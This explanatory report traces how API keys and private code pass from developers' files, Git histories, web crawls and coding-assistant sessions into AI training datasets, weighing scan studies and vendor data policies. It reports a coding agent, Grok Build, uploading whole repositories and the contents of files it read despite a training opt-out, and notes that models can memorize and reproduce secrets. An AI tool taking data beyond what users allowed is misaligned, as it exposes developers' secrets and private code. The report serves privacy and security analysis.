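# How API keys and private code from developer tools end up in AI training data

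## How does text from a developer's computer become training data?

Language models learn to write software from code that people have written, usually public code from the internet, as Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues note in *SWHForest* (2026). Some companies also use records of programmers working with AI tools. This data sometimes includes passwords, access keys and code that its owners meant to keep private. Many steps separate a developer's file from a model's output, and evidence that one step happened doesn't show that the others did.

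### Secrets and the files they sit in

A secret, or credential, is a string of characters that grants access to a system, such as a password, an access token, a private encryption key or an API key. An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another. An API key works like a password for a program, which sends the key with each request. The service grants access to anyone who has the key. A secret is live as long as its service accepts it.

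Software can hardly do without API keys. A web shop has to present a key to its payment service every time it charges a card, even when nobody is at the keyboard, so the key has to be stored somewhere the program can read it. The quickest option is to put it directly in the code. Many developers instead use a separate configuration file, or a file called .env, from which the program loads its settings when it starts. Keys also end up in test scripts, because the person writing the test wants to see a real request go through.

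The standard advice is to keep secrets out of any code that other people will see, but developers find this hard. Basak, Neil and colleagues (2023), in *What Challenges Do Developers Face About Checked-in Secrets in Software Artifacts?*, examined 779 questions developers posted on question-and-answer sites between 2008 and 2021. The largest group, 149 questions, was about where to put secrets when a program moves to the server that will run it. Others were about how to publish a project that works when a stranger copies it, without revealing the key.

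*Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 109 developers, 33 of whom had experienced a leak. One wrote, "I mistakenly pushed my .env file which includes all of my API keys". The respondents were freelancers and GitHub users who chose to answer, so the 30% figure can't be generalized to all developers. But the leaks they described were ordinary ones, in which someone typed a key into the code or pushed a settings file along with everything else.

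### Why a deleted secret survives

A repository is a project's files together with the record of their changes. Developers usually keep that record with a program called Git, which all 109 respondents used. Each saved version is a commit, and the sequence of commits is the commit history. Pushing a repository to a host such as GitHub uploads the commit history along with the current files.

Suppose a developer writes a test script for her web shop, pastes in the key to her payment service, commits the script and pushes it to a public repository. The next day she notices the key, deletes that line and commits again. The current script no longer contains the key, but Git normally keeps old versions, so anyone can still find it in the first commit with a few clicks. The second commit can also show the key, because developers usually view a commit as a diff, which lists the lines added and removed,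 including the one with the key.

Git lets developers rewrite the history, but GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that the old commits may remain in other people's copies, in cached views on GitHub and in pull requests (proposals to merge a change, with the discussion attached). A colleague who still has an old copy can accidentally bring the key back with two routine commands.

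Software Heritage, a non-profit archive, copies public repositories at intervals and keeps the copies regardless of what the owner does later. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) compared successive copies of 111 million repositories. In about 75,000 of them, someone had altered the history and removed files with names typical of secrets, but the archive still had the files. Names are only a rough guide, since harmless files can also have "key" in their names, but the researchers checked a random sample by hand and found private material. The count also leaves out any secret that its owner removed before the archive could copy it.

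This is why GitHub tells developers to revoke the secret first, so that the service stops accepting it, and only then to consider whether a rewrite is worth the trouble. Of the 14 developers whom Krause and colleagues interviewed about leaks they had experienced, three had neither revoked nor replaced the secret, and Ana hasn't done either yet.

### The stages of training

The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* divides code model training into pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

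The survey describes pretraining as the foundational stage, in which a model learns the patterns of programming languages from very large collections of code. Training software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token a little more likely. This procedure handles a key like any other text, so if the line with Ana's key is in the collection, training also makes the model a little more likely to predict her key.

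These collections hold more than finished program files. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained on part of a dataset that contains 783 GB of source code, 54 GB of GitHub issues (bug reports and the discussion under them), 13 GB of notebooks and 32 GB of commits. The dataset reflects developers' removal requests only up to February 2023, so a model from 2026 can learn from text that its author took down years earlier.

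Many developers of leading models now follow pretraining directly with midtraining, a stage of further training on selected data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes one such stage at the chip company NVIDIA in unusual detail. Pull requests and the issues linked to them made up 40.8% of the text, whole repositories 20%, code changes 3%, and logs, including the output of servers that build and test software, 1.2%. Another 10% was recorded sessions of coding agents, which are AI tools that read files, run commands and edit code on a developer's behalf.

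Some of the code-change data came from the full commit histories of 6,550 repositories, ordered from oldest version to newest. The secret Ana deleted would still appear in the older versions in data like this unless a filter removed it. The NVIDIA team does remove secrets from this data. Logs carry a similar risk. One developer interviewed by Krause and colleagues had leaked a secret through the log files of GitHub's automated workflows. NVIDIA also uses logs from that service, again with secrets redacted (replaced by a placeholder).

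Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of requests paired with good responses. A developer's question to an assistant and the code the developer finally kept could serve as one such example.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the common form, in which an agent works on a copy of a real repository in a sealed-off environment and earns a reward if the resulting code passes the tests. Customers' sessions can replace these exercises. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how the coding-tool company Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards and can release an updated model about every five hours.

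A secret reaches the weights less directly in this last stage, reinforcement learning. In pretraining the model learns to predict the file itself, whereas here it is trained on its own actions, so a key in the repository matters mainly if the model writes it out. Singhal and colleagues make a similar distinction in their recorded agent sessions, where the model learns to predict what the agent wrote but not the file contents or command output the agent received.

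### Sending, telemetry, retention and training

Someone who asks whether a coding tool "takes my code" may mean any of four things, and a setting that stops one may not stop the others.

The model usually runs on a company's servers, so the tool has to send text there to get an answer. If Ana has her test script open when she asks for help on Monday, the tool can send the API key in it along with her question. An agent can also pick up a secret that isn't in any file it opened. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that when a program prints a credential to the screen, the credential can end up in the text the model is working from.

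Telemetry measures how the tool runs, such as its speed and its errors. Anthropic's *Data usage*, the policy page for its coding agent Claude Code, states that these measurements include no code or file paths. Usage data is a wider term that includes the material useful for training: the prompts, surrounding code, suggestions, edits and commands that a tool records while someone works with it.

Some business customers get a contract term called zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or outputs after answering a request, though the tool still sends it the prompts. Tools can also keep copies on the developer's computer. By default, Claude Code saves readable transcripts there for 30 days, so a key that appears in a session is also stored in a second file.

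Training is a further step, in which a company uses the data to adjust a model. A company may keep data without ever training on it. For example, when users share session transcripts through one of Anthropic's feedback prompts, the company keeps them for up to six months but says it won't train on them.

Opting out of training does not always stop a tool from uploading code. In a case from July 2026, The Hacker News reported that Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, had been uploading entire repositories with their commit histories to the company's storage. It did so even with the "Improve the model" setting turned off, because that setting controlled training, not uploads. The researcher who intercepted the traffic could prove that the code was sent and stored, but nobody showed that xAI trained on it.

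### From file to harm

For a secret to do harm by way of a model, eight things have to happen:

1. The secret is in a file.
2. The file leaves the developer's machine.
3. A company or a crawler (a program that copies web pages or repositories automatically) stores it.
4. Someone selects the stored text for training.
5. The secret survives the filters.
6. The model memorizes it, so that it can reproduce the string.
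7. The model outputs it.
8. The secret still works.

If any one of them fails, no harm follows by this path. A much shorter path involves no model, because somebody can read Ana's public repository on Monday evening and use the key. Krause and colleagues report that Toyota's credential for a data server went onto GitHub in 2017 and stayed valid for more than five years, exposing the accounts of 296,019 customers to anyone who found it.

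Whether Ana's key ends up in a dataset depends on when a crawler copies her repository and which parts of the copy the dataset's makers use. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a large public dataset, The Stack v2, built from the Software Heritage archive using only the latest version of each repository's main branch. If the archive last copied Ana's repository on Monday night, that version contains the key. If it last copied the repository on Wednesday, the script is clean, but the archive also holds Monday's commit, so a dataset built from commit histories could still include the key. The same team collected pull requests separately, with the code before and after each change. If Ana had deleted the key through a pull request on Tuesday, the "before" code would contain it.

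When a developer asks an AI assistant about a script and includes an API key in the text, the key is sent to the provider's server even if the script was never committed. Deleting the key from the script later doesn't remove the server's copy. Making the repository private keeps crawlers out but doesn't prevent this. Whether the text becomes training data depends on the provider's terms for retention and training.

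The last route is the workspace, meaning the folder that a coding tool has open and everything in it. Suppose Ana starts a new tool on Friday, and while she asks about the colour of a button, it uploads the whole repository, including Monday's commit. In the Grok Build case, the repository upload left out files that a developer had never committed, but the tool sent the contents of any file the agent read, including a test .env file with planted passwords.

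Whichever route the key takes, filters may still remove it. Singhal and colleagues, for example, discard an entire repository if they find a cloud or API key meant for use on a server. Even if the key gets through, a model may not memorize it. Researchers measure memorization by comparing a model's output with known text. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, got code models to reproduce real secrets, which shows that memorization does happen.

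The key may no longer work, but *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites earlier research in which many secrets on GitHub remained valid long after the commit. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for connecting AI tools to other services, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. Secrets that pass through a model, rather than coming straight from GitHub, have months or years to expire, so the share that still works is probably lower. Ana can make every copy of her key useless by asking the payment service to cancel it.

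## How do secrets in public code and web pages get into training datasets?

Ana's key would be one among tens of millions. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but it publishes its counting rules.

### How many secrets are in public code?

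Many services start all their keys with the same few characters, so software can recognise those keys by their form. Secrets that GitGuardian could tie to a particular service in this way made up 55.4% of its 2025 count. The rest were passwords and other strings with no standard form, which a machine-learning model classifies as real credentials or dummies based on the surrounding code. GitGuardian can't automatically test whether these strings still work, so its total is not a count of live secrets. The company excludes repositories with abnormal leak rates, and it re-ran its current method on records back to 2021 to make the yearly totals comparable.

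Public commits rose 43% to about 1.94 billion. New leaked secrets grew slightly more slowly, so there were slightly fewer per commit than the year before. GitGuardian partly credits the lower rate to GitHub's push protection, which checks each push for recognisable secrets and blocks it if it finds any, unless the developer overrides the block.

In *How Bad Can It Git*, Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) made the first large measurement of secrets leaked in public code. They monitored new public commits for almost six months and searched a snapshot covering 13% of open-source repositories. To avoid false alarms, they looked only for private key files and for keys with distinctive formats from 11 major platforms. GitGuardian looks for far more kinds of secret, so comparing its total with theirs wouldn't show how much leakage has grown since.

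Private code is more likely to contain secrets than public code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored and in 5.6% of the public ones. It attributes the difference to developers taking less care when they don't expect outsiders to see their code. The internal repositories presumably belong to its customers, who may not be typical. Crawlers can't reach this code, so its secrets get into public datasets only if somebody publishes the code or copies the key somewhere public.

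Developers now also put keys in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to other services. The 24,008 secrets mentioned earlier are those GitGuardian found in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. The people who leaked them were often following setup guides for popular MCP tools, which show the key written straight into the file.

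Public code on sites other than GitHub also contains secrets. Luke Marshall, a security engineer, scanned 5.6 million public repositories on the rival host GitLab and found 17,430 secrets that still worked, according to Techzine's *Large-scale GitLab scan reveals more than 17,000 leaked secrets*. Zimmermann reports another 8,792 from 22 million public projects on sites where people write and run code in the browser, in *Thousands of Live Secrets Found Across Four Cloud Development Environments*. One of these was a GitHub employee's token with permission to change GitHub's own code.

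### Do commits made with AI leak more?

GitGuardian reports a leak rate of 3.2% for commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. It identifies the Claude Code commits by a line in the commit message that names the tool as co-author.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. GitGuardian describes the 1.5% as the share of commits that expose a credential, but dividing total secrets by total commits gives the same figure, and that calculation counts a commit with ten keys ten times. The 3.2% doesn't fit the company's own monthly figures. GitGuardian reports that Claude Code commits peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 (3.1%) in August and were at 13 per 1,000 in December, about the same as human commits. A yearly average can't be higher than the highest month, and very heavy use of the tool in December should have pulled it lower still. However, Claude Code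 commits made up 0.4% of what the company scanned and 0.9% of the leaks, which does fit a leak rate about double the overall one.

Even if the rate did double, that wouldn't show that Claude Code caused the increase. From April on, its average commit had about twice as many lines as a human one, so the number of secrets per line may have been about the same. The tool's users may also differ from other developers. More than half of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 had made their first commit that year, and if beginners took up Claude Code more than others did, their mistakes would be counted in its figures. To separate the effect of the tool from that of its users, someone would have to compare similar developers doing similar work with and without it. GitGuardian itself writes that the gap "should not be read as a simple tool failure".

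There is also evidence against treating AI tools as a single group. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with human ones and found code that seemed to contain a hardcoded credential in 2.2% of the human pull requests and 0.9% of the agents'. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Code and 0.5% for both OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Claude Code is therefore above the human rate in both comparisons, while the other agents bring the average well below it. From either comparison, I would conclude only that leak rates differ among tools, which also have different users.

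### From web pages to a crawl

Ordinary web pages also contain secrets. AI developers often start building their datasets from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that anyone can download. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how Truffle Security, which makes the secret scanner TruffleHog, searched one release of the archive.

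The team scanned Common Crawl's December 2024 archive, which holds about 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages in 90,000 large files. Twenty servers downloaded the files, split them into separate records and ran TruffleHog on the contents. When TruffleHog found a string that looked like a secret, it tried the string on the matching service. The team counted only the strings that the service accepted, and found 11,908 live secrets.

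The secrets were on 2.76 million pages, or about one in a thousand, and 63% of them appeared on more than one page. One key for WalkScore, a service that rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times on 1,871 subdomains. Leon found that some software firms use the same key on all their clients' sites, which can lead to this kind of repetition.

Mailchimp, an email marketing service, had the most exposed keys, with nearly 1,500 different ones. Developers had written them into forms and scripts that the browser downloads with the page, where any visitor can read them, instead of keeping them on the server. One page contained 17 live addresses for posting messages into a company's Slack channels.

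The headline goes beyond what the scan found. Truffle Security did not examine DeepSeek's training data, and Leon says the company has no access to proprietary datasets. The headline is based on the fact that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trains on Common Crawl. But Common Crawl publishes many archives, and DeepSeek released its V3 model in the same month as the scanned archive, so V3 is very unlikely to have trained on it. Earlier archives probably held many of the same keys, since a key can stay on a page for years.

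Developers filter the raw archive before training on it. They usually extract the readable text from each page first, which removes much of the code that contained the Mailchimp keys. Then they remove duplicates and pages that look like junk. Some secrets will get through, but a scan of the raw archive can't show how many, or which ones ended up in DeepSeek's training data.

### How public code becomes a dataset

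The best-documented code collections are the three versions of The Stack. BigCode, a collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, made the first two. Hugging Face made the third, which came out in 2026. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the raw collection has grown from 6.4 terabytes in 2022 to 113.7 terabytes now.

Hugging Face's *The Stack Dedup* explains that BigCode started the first version of The Stack with a list of 220.92 million repository names. The names came from GH Archive, a public log of activity on GitHub, and covered 2015 to early 2022. Only 137.36 million of those repositories were public. Owners who deleted a repository or made it private before the download kept it out of that dataset.

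Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* combines the repository names in GH Archive and the Software Heritage archive. A crawler downloaded the then-current version of each repository's main branch from GitHub, without the commit history. It skipped binary files, files over 5 megabytes, and forks (copies of a repository under another account) with fewer than five stars, GitHub's version of a like. The crawl ended on 7 August 2025, after covering 224 million repositories.

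Software then looked for licences. Hugging Face dropped code whose licence restricts reuse and kept code with a permissive licence or none. The code for Ana's web shop would pass this check if she had never added a licence, even though nobody else would have the right to reuse it.

The software then removed near-copies by grouping files that were at least about 70% alike and keeping one file from each group for the training set, choosing the one from the repository with the most stars. As a result, a key can end up in the training set even after its owner has deleted it from her own file. Suppose a popular project copied Ana's test script on Monday, with the key in it, and Ana cleaned her own file before the crawl. The two scripts are still nearly identical, so the software keeps the popular project's copy and discards hers.

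Finally, quality filters removed files that seemed useless for training, and a detection model replaced the keys and passwords it recognised with placeholders. Hugging Face says some keys may remain in the resulting 15.9-terabyte training set. The company also offers the raw collection to people who prefer to do their own filtering, and warns them that the files are unaltered and may contain credentials and API keys.

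For The Stack v2, BigCode published only file identifiers, and users downloaded the files themselves from Software Heritage. A maintainer explained on Hugging Face that the team had removed emails and API keys from its own training files, but that the originals in the archive still contained them. Two developers could therefore both say they had trained on The Stack v2 even if one used redacted files and the other used the originals.

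One crawl also supplies many later datasets. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) draws code from The Stack v2, and *Common Corpus* (2025) takes about 283 billion tokens of code from the first two versions of The Stack. *EngGPT2* describes a 2026 model trained on a dataset that BigCode had derived from The Stack v1.2 and cleaned of names, passwords and email addresses. Each of these inherits the secrets that the earlier makers missed, unless its own makers search for them again and remove them.

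Some datasets, such as NVIDIA's midtraining data, include the commit history, which The Stack v3 leaves out. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) lists several, including one with the before-and-after contents of files from 57.7 million commits. Chopra measured 306 randomly chosen repositories and found that a typical history holds the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. Most edits are small, so a new version usually repeats nearly all of the previous one. A key that stays in a file through ten edits appears in at least ten versions of that file, and repetition makes a model more likely to memorize a string.

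The usual tool for removing near-copies would reduce those versions to about two, but it might not keep the right ones. Chopra ran BigCode's script across file histories, and it kept the current version of only 40–52% of files because it ignores dates when choosing which version to keep. He was studying old bugs and benchmark answers, not secrets, but the same problem would apply to deleted keys. If the script keeps Monday's version of Ana's file, the dataset will contain her key. Sorting the versions newest first nearly fixes this for files that still exist. As far as Chopra knows, no published dataset has applied the tool across versions, and datasets meant to teach editing need the older versions anyway.

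### Copies that outlive the repository

Deleting the whole repository would remove it from Ana's GitHub page but not from everywhere else. *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live* describes how Truffle Security's researchers rebuilt a repository in 2026 after it had gone offline. The repository had exposed an administrator's token belonging to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. GitHub's public event feed and GH Archive both keep records of commits. As long as a single fork exists, anyone can still retrieve commits from a deleted repository, and even from some private ones.

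Software Heritage also keeps its copies. The Stack v2 took its files from this archive, so it may include code from repositories that were no longer on GitHub. The Stack v3 used the archive only for its list of repository names and downloaded the files from GitHub, so it couldn't include repositories that no longer existed there.

Search engines also keep temporary copies of pages, which people easily mistake for training data. In 2025 the security company Lasso used Microsoft's Copilot assistant to retrieve files from repositories that had briefly been public before going private. An assistant that can look things up can show a file without having memorized it, so a copy in a search engine's cache would explain the finding as well as training would. The finding is therefore not evidence of training, though the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news and monitoring service, presented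 it as a result of GitHub Copilot's training on public code.

Developers can ask to have their code removed from The Stack dataset. Hugging Face applies these requests before each new release, but this doesn't change copies that others have already downloaded. The Turing Way, an open handbook on research practice, reports that only 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared the data for its StarCoder model. It also describes removing particular information from a trained model as an unsolved technical problem.

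### Live secrets in published datasets

The Common Crawl scan did not show whether secrets remain after developers turn raw material into training data. Truffle Security has since scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face, where most open training data is available. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports that the scan found 221,303 different live secrets in 6,003 datasets.

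That is under 1% of the roughly 815,000 datasets on the site, but developers have used some of the affected datasets to train well-known open models. The Stack and its offshoots contained 51,571 live secrets. Dolma, the family of datasets that the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its own open models, contained 28,110. Each count covers several versions and mixtures, so neither is a figure for any one model's training run. Still, this is much better evidence than the DeepSeek headline had, because developers had prepared and published the scanned data for training. Ayrey says he can't tell for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose makers keep their data private.

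Most of these secrets first leaked somewhere else and were then picked up by a crawler. People built new datasets out of the old ones, so 44% of the secrets ended up in more than one dataset and 19,380 in ten or more. Publishers sometimes leak their own secrets too. Among the live Hugging Face tokens that the team could trace, about 700 came from scraped material, and 63 belonged to people who had accidentally uploaded them with their own data.

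The most copied secret came from a ChatGPT conversation rather than a repository. Someone pasted in a key for Infura, a service that connects programs to blockchains. The conversation became part of WildChat, a public collection of chats, and the key is now in 1,131 datasets. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched for secrets in a public collection of chats about code. The researchers used pattern matching and a trained classifier to pick out 209 conversations, read them, and found real secrets in 111. Some of the keys were still in use.

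The largest measurement of a single code collection is Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (September 2026), which covers the raw version of The Stack v3. In late July 2026, almost a year after the crawl, the company tested the secrets it had found, and 543,699 still worked. Half had been exposed for more than two years. Hugging Face offers this version without redaction, so the figure includes secrets that filtering might remove before training.

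Truffle Security also argues that leaks are becoming more common per file. It found 3.72 live secrets per million files last changed in 2014, and 11.62 per million for files from 2025. I don't think these figures are enough to show that. Owners of the 2014 secrets had twelve years to cancel them before the test, and some of the services will have shut down, so newer files would contain more live secrets even if developers had always leaked at the same rate. The file counts are also uncertain. Truffle Security divides by a total of 58.5 billion files, but Hugging Face lists 43.9 billion and stored no scannable contents for 28.3 billion of those.

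Its findings on push protection explain why secrets keep getting into public code. GitHub turned the feature on by default for public repositories in February 2024, and 199,843 of the live secrets were in files changed after that. Push protection seems to roughly halve the rate at which the secrets it recognises get into public code. But 51.8% of the live secrets had forms that it doesn't block by default, such as login strings for MongoDB databases and Google API keys. Some Google API keys are meant to appear in web pages, and these look exactly like the ones that can run up a bill for their owner.

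### Agent sessions that users publish

A coding agent's session log records the developer's prompts, the commands the agent ran, their output, and often the contents of files. It can therefore contain a key that was never in the repository. Until recently these logs mostly stayed on developers' computers, but many are now public.

Some developers commit logs of their coding agent sessions with their code. A tool called SpecStory saves agent conversations as text files inside the project, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collected 14,789 of these sessions from 1,441 public repositories. It also included 5,785 sessions from people who had opted in to Entire, a similar logging tool. Agents that run on GitHub's servers leave public records too, and *AgentLogs* (2026) gathered data on 635,886 such sessions from public repositories. A crawler that copies whole repositories will copy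 the committed logs unless a filter drops that kind of file.

Other developers upload their logs deliberately. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (April 2026) announced that users could publish sessions from Claude Code, Codex and another agent, Pi, straight from the folders where the agents store them. It said "No preprocessing needed" and suggested building training data as one use. But Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* warns that the files can include secrets, private code and screenshots, and tells users to review and redact them before publishing. Hugging Face also scans public uploads and emails the owner if it finds a live secret, as Ayrey notes, but by then the file is already online.

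It is unclear how much has leaked this way. The closest thing to a measurement is GitGuardian's count of secrets in workspaces made public by users of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent formerly called Moltbot. Within days of OpenClaw becoming hugely popular in January 2026, GitGuardian had found more than 180 secrets, including one that gave access to a healthcare company's entire internal documentation.

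Several tools try to clean logs before they leave the developer's computer. The simplest approach is to search for secrets the developer already knows about. The programmer Simon Willison publishes his Claude Code sessions and worries about exposing a key, so he wrote a small program that does this (Willison 2026, *scan-for-secrets 0.1*). It searches files for the keys the user gives it, including the altered forms that keys take when software stores them as data. This works for keys in any format, but it misses any that the user has forgotten.

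Pattern scanners can find forgotten keys if the keys have a familiar format. *pi-share-hf*, a tool for the Pi agent, redacts known secrets, runs the pattern scanner TruffleHog, has a language model review each session, and then lets the user inspect the results and reject any of them before uploading. *DataClaw* redacts and publishes a whole conversation history with a single command, which is convenient but makes it easy to publish without reading the history first. *opentraces* scans every field of the log but still warns users that "no redaction is perfect". Trace Commons also strips secrets on the user's machine, and it accepts sessions only from public, openly licensed projects. This limits the exposure of private code, but sessions from public projects can still contain a developer's private keys.

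Researchers who collect the logs also clean them. *SWE-chat* (2026), which assembled the Entire sessions, used one program to remove names and contact details and TruffleHog to remove credentials before releasing its dataset. This did not change the original logs, which stayed in the developers' public repositories.

The safest method is to publish no text. *TraceLab* (2026) keeps the length of each message, the number of tokens and the timing, and deletes the prompts, commands and file contents. By July 2026 it covered 8,058 sessions from 52 people, according to SyFI, the University of Washington group that runs it. Researchers can use this data to study how much load agents put on the servers they run on, but nobody could use it to teach a model to program.

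## When do coding assistants' usage records become training data?

Most session logs never become public, but the company that runs the assistant receives much of the same text while the developer works. Whether it trains on that text depends on the company, the plan and the account's settings.

### What an assistant sends

Suppose Ana moves her web shop's code to a private repository and keeps the payment key in a .env file that she never commits. Crawlers can't reach the code or the key, but a coding assistant can still send the key to the assistant's provider.

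A developer might include an API key in a prompt herself. When a payment fails, the quickest way to get help is to paste in the whole error message, which may contain the failed request and its key. The Infura key that spread to 1,131 public datasets also started in a chat.

Ana can also send a key to a coding assistant without asking it anything. The assistant needs the surrounding code to suggest the next line, so if she edits a script just below a hardcoded key, the key is part of that context. GitHub lists the code around the cursor among the data it may collect from its assistant, Copilot.

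Coding agents can pick up more, because they choose what to read. If Ana asks why the checkout fails, the agent might open the .env file to check the settings, or run a test that prints them to the screen. Either way the key becomes part of the session, though Ana never mentioned it. Anthropic says the Claude Code transcripts that users can share with it include file contents as part of the conversation.

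Some tools upload code before anyone asks a question. If a developer lets Cursor index a project to make it searchable, Cursor uploads the code in small chunks, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. The server turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discards the readable text. Cursor may keep the embeddings and the file names. Requests go through Cursor's servers even when developers use their own API key for a model, because Cursor assembles the final prompt there.

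### GitHub's policy of April 2026

In early March 2026, GitHub still said it didn't train on data from any Copilot plan (Classmethod, 2026). On 25 March it announced that this would change for individual users. Since 24 April, GitHub has used interaction data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ for training unless the user opts out. Anyone who had already turned off data collection for product improvement stays opted out.

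Copilot's usage data includes what users send to it, the suggestions they accept or modify, the code around the cursor, and any comments and documentation they write. GitHub may also collect file names, the repository's structure, how users move through it, and their ratings of suggestions. File names can reveal a client's name or an unannounced product, though they rarely contain an API key.

Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise are exempt, and so is any repository that an enterprise owns. The exemption therefore covers an employee who uses a personal plan on such a repository, but it may not cover a freelancer who uses one on a small client's private repository.

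GitHub can share the data with other companies in its corporate family, including its owner, Microsoft. Those companies may use it to develop AI, but a user's opt-out applies to them too, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*. Tenki, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, says that outside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which supply some of Copilot's models, may process the data on GitHub's behalf but can't use it for their own training.

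In the UK and the European Economic Area, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis for using people's personal data without their consent. Users there can object.

### Why private repositories are only partly excluded

GitHub says it doesn't train on the content of private repositories "at rest", meaning the copy it stores. It chose that phrase deliberately, because Copilot has to process private code when someone uses it in a private repository. GitHub treats the snippets Copilot processes this way as interaction data and may train on them unless the user has opted out.

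GitHub can therefore train on a line of code once Copilot has processed it, even though the copy stored in the private repository is off limits. GitHub won't train on Ana's private repository if she never uses Copilot, but if she uses it every day for a year, Copilot may process most of the code she works on, a few lines at a time.

The setting also applies per account, not per repository. Ana can opt out, but if a colleague works on the same private code with Copilot Free and leaves the setting on, GitHub may train on snippets from his sessions.

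The exclusion doesn't protect the .env file either. Ana never committed it, so GitHub has no copy at rest, and the key can reach GitHub only through her use of Copilot. Her remaining protections are the opt-out and the filters that GitHub says it applies to sensitive data.

### GitHub's reason and the objections

GitHub built its first models from public data and code samples written for the purpose. Over the past year it added interaction data from Microsoft employees, and it reports "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages", meaning that developers kept a larger share of suggestions. GitHub gives no figures, and developers can accept code that later turns out to be wrong. The claim is still plausible, because public repositories mostly contain finished code, while usage records also include the suggestions that developers rejected or had to fix.

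The Microsoft result is a reason to want such data, but it doesn't show that GitHub needs to collect it by default. GitHub argues that including developers outside Microsoft would help the models with a wider range of work.

Many users disliked the change. Tenki counted 275 thumbs-down reactions and 12 upvotes on GitHub's announcement thread. People who react to such a thread aren't a fair sample of Copilot's users, but the merit of one of their main complaints, that opt-out is the wrong default, doesn't depend on how many people share it. An opt-out setting includes people who never saw the notice. GitHub responds that it announced the change in advance and that users who opt out keep every feature.

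The person who controls the setting may not own the code. The New Stack quotes a commenter who defends GitHub's different treatment of individuals and businesses as normal for business software, but concedes that code feels more sensitive because it "might literally be your employer's IP". GitHub says its contracts with business customers forbid it to train on their data. A client whose freelancer uses a personal plan has no such contract, and the freelancer's editor may send the client's payment key.

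Some employers have responded by restricting personal plans. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) allows them for university code only if the developer has turned training off and obtained written approval in advance.

Other companies ask customers before training on their data. The terms of Zed, a code editor, bar Zed and its AI providers from doing so unless the customer explicitly opts in. Companies that ask get data from fewer people, and those who agree may not be typical users.

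### Cursor users' data in Grok 4.5

Cursor has said more than GitHub about how much usage data it trains on. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (July 2026) announced a model that the company had trained jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The training data included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", which recorded how users and agents worked with codebases and software tools.

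Cursor has since been renamed Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported on 30 November in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. The old name is clearer here because xAI already had a separate coding agent called Grok Build, which uploaded whole repositories.

Trillions of tokens is far more than the about 283 billion that the Common Corpus dataset took from the first two versions of The Stack. But session records are repetitive, because an agent may read the same file many times in one task. Cursor hasn't said how much of the text was repeated, how much came from users and how much from its models, or whether it removed duplicates. Duplicates matter for secrets because a model can more easily memorize a key that appears in fifty requests than one that appears once.

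Cursor's main control is a setting called Privacy Mode. Cursor said on its data-use page in June 2026, the month before Grok 4.5's release, that it wouldn't train on customer data when Privacy Mode was on. With the setting off, it could store prompts, code and editor actions and train its models on them. The Grok 4.5 announcement doesn't mention Privacy Mode, so the evidence that private sessions stayed out of the training data is Cursor's general promise.

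Cursor's *Privacy and data* says that Privacy Mode works the same way for Grok 4.5 as for every other model. That statement covers developers' current use of Grok 4.5, not which past sessions were used to train it.

It is also unclear whether users with Privacy Mode off could have expected their data to help train a Grok model. As of February 2026, Cursor said in its Slack app directory listing that it might use such data to improve its own product "but never for third-party training". SpaceX and Cursor were still separate companies when Grok 4.5 came out, since SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company only on 14 August, according to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. But Cursor may have regarded a jointly trained model as its own, and it hasn't said whether SpaceXAI received the data or only the finished model.

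### Composer and live sessions

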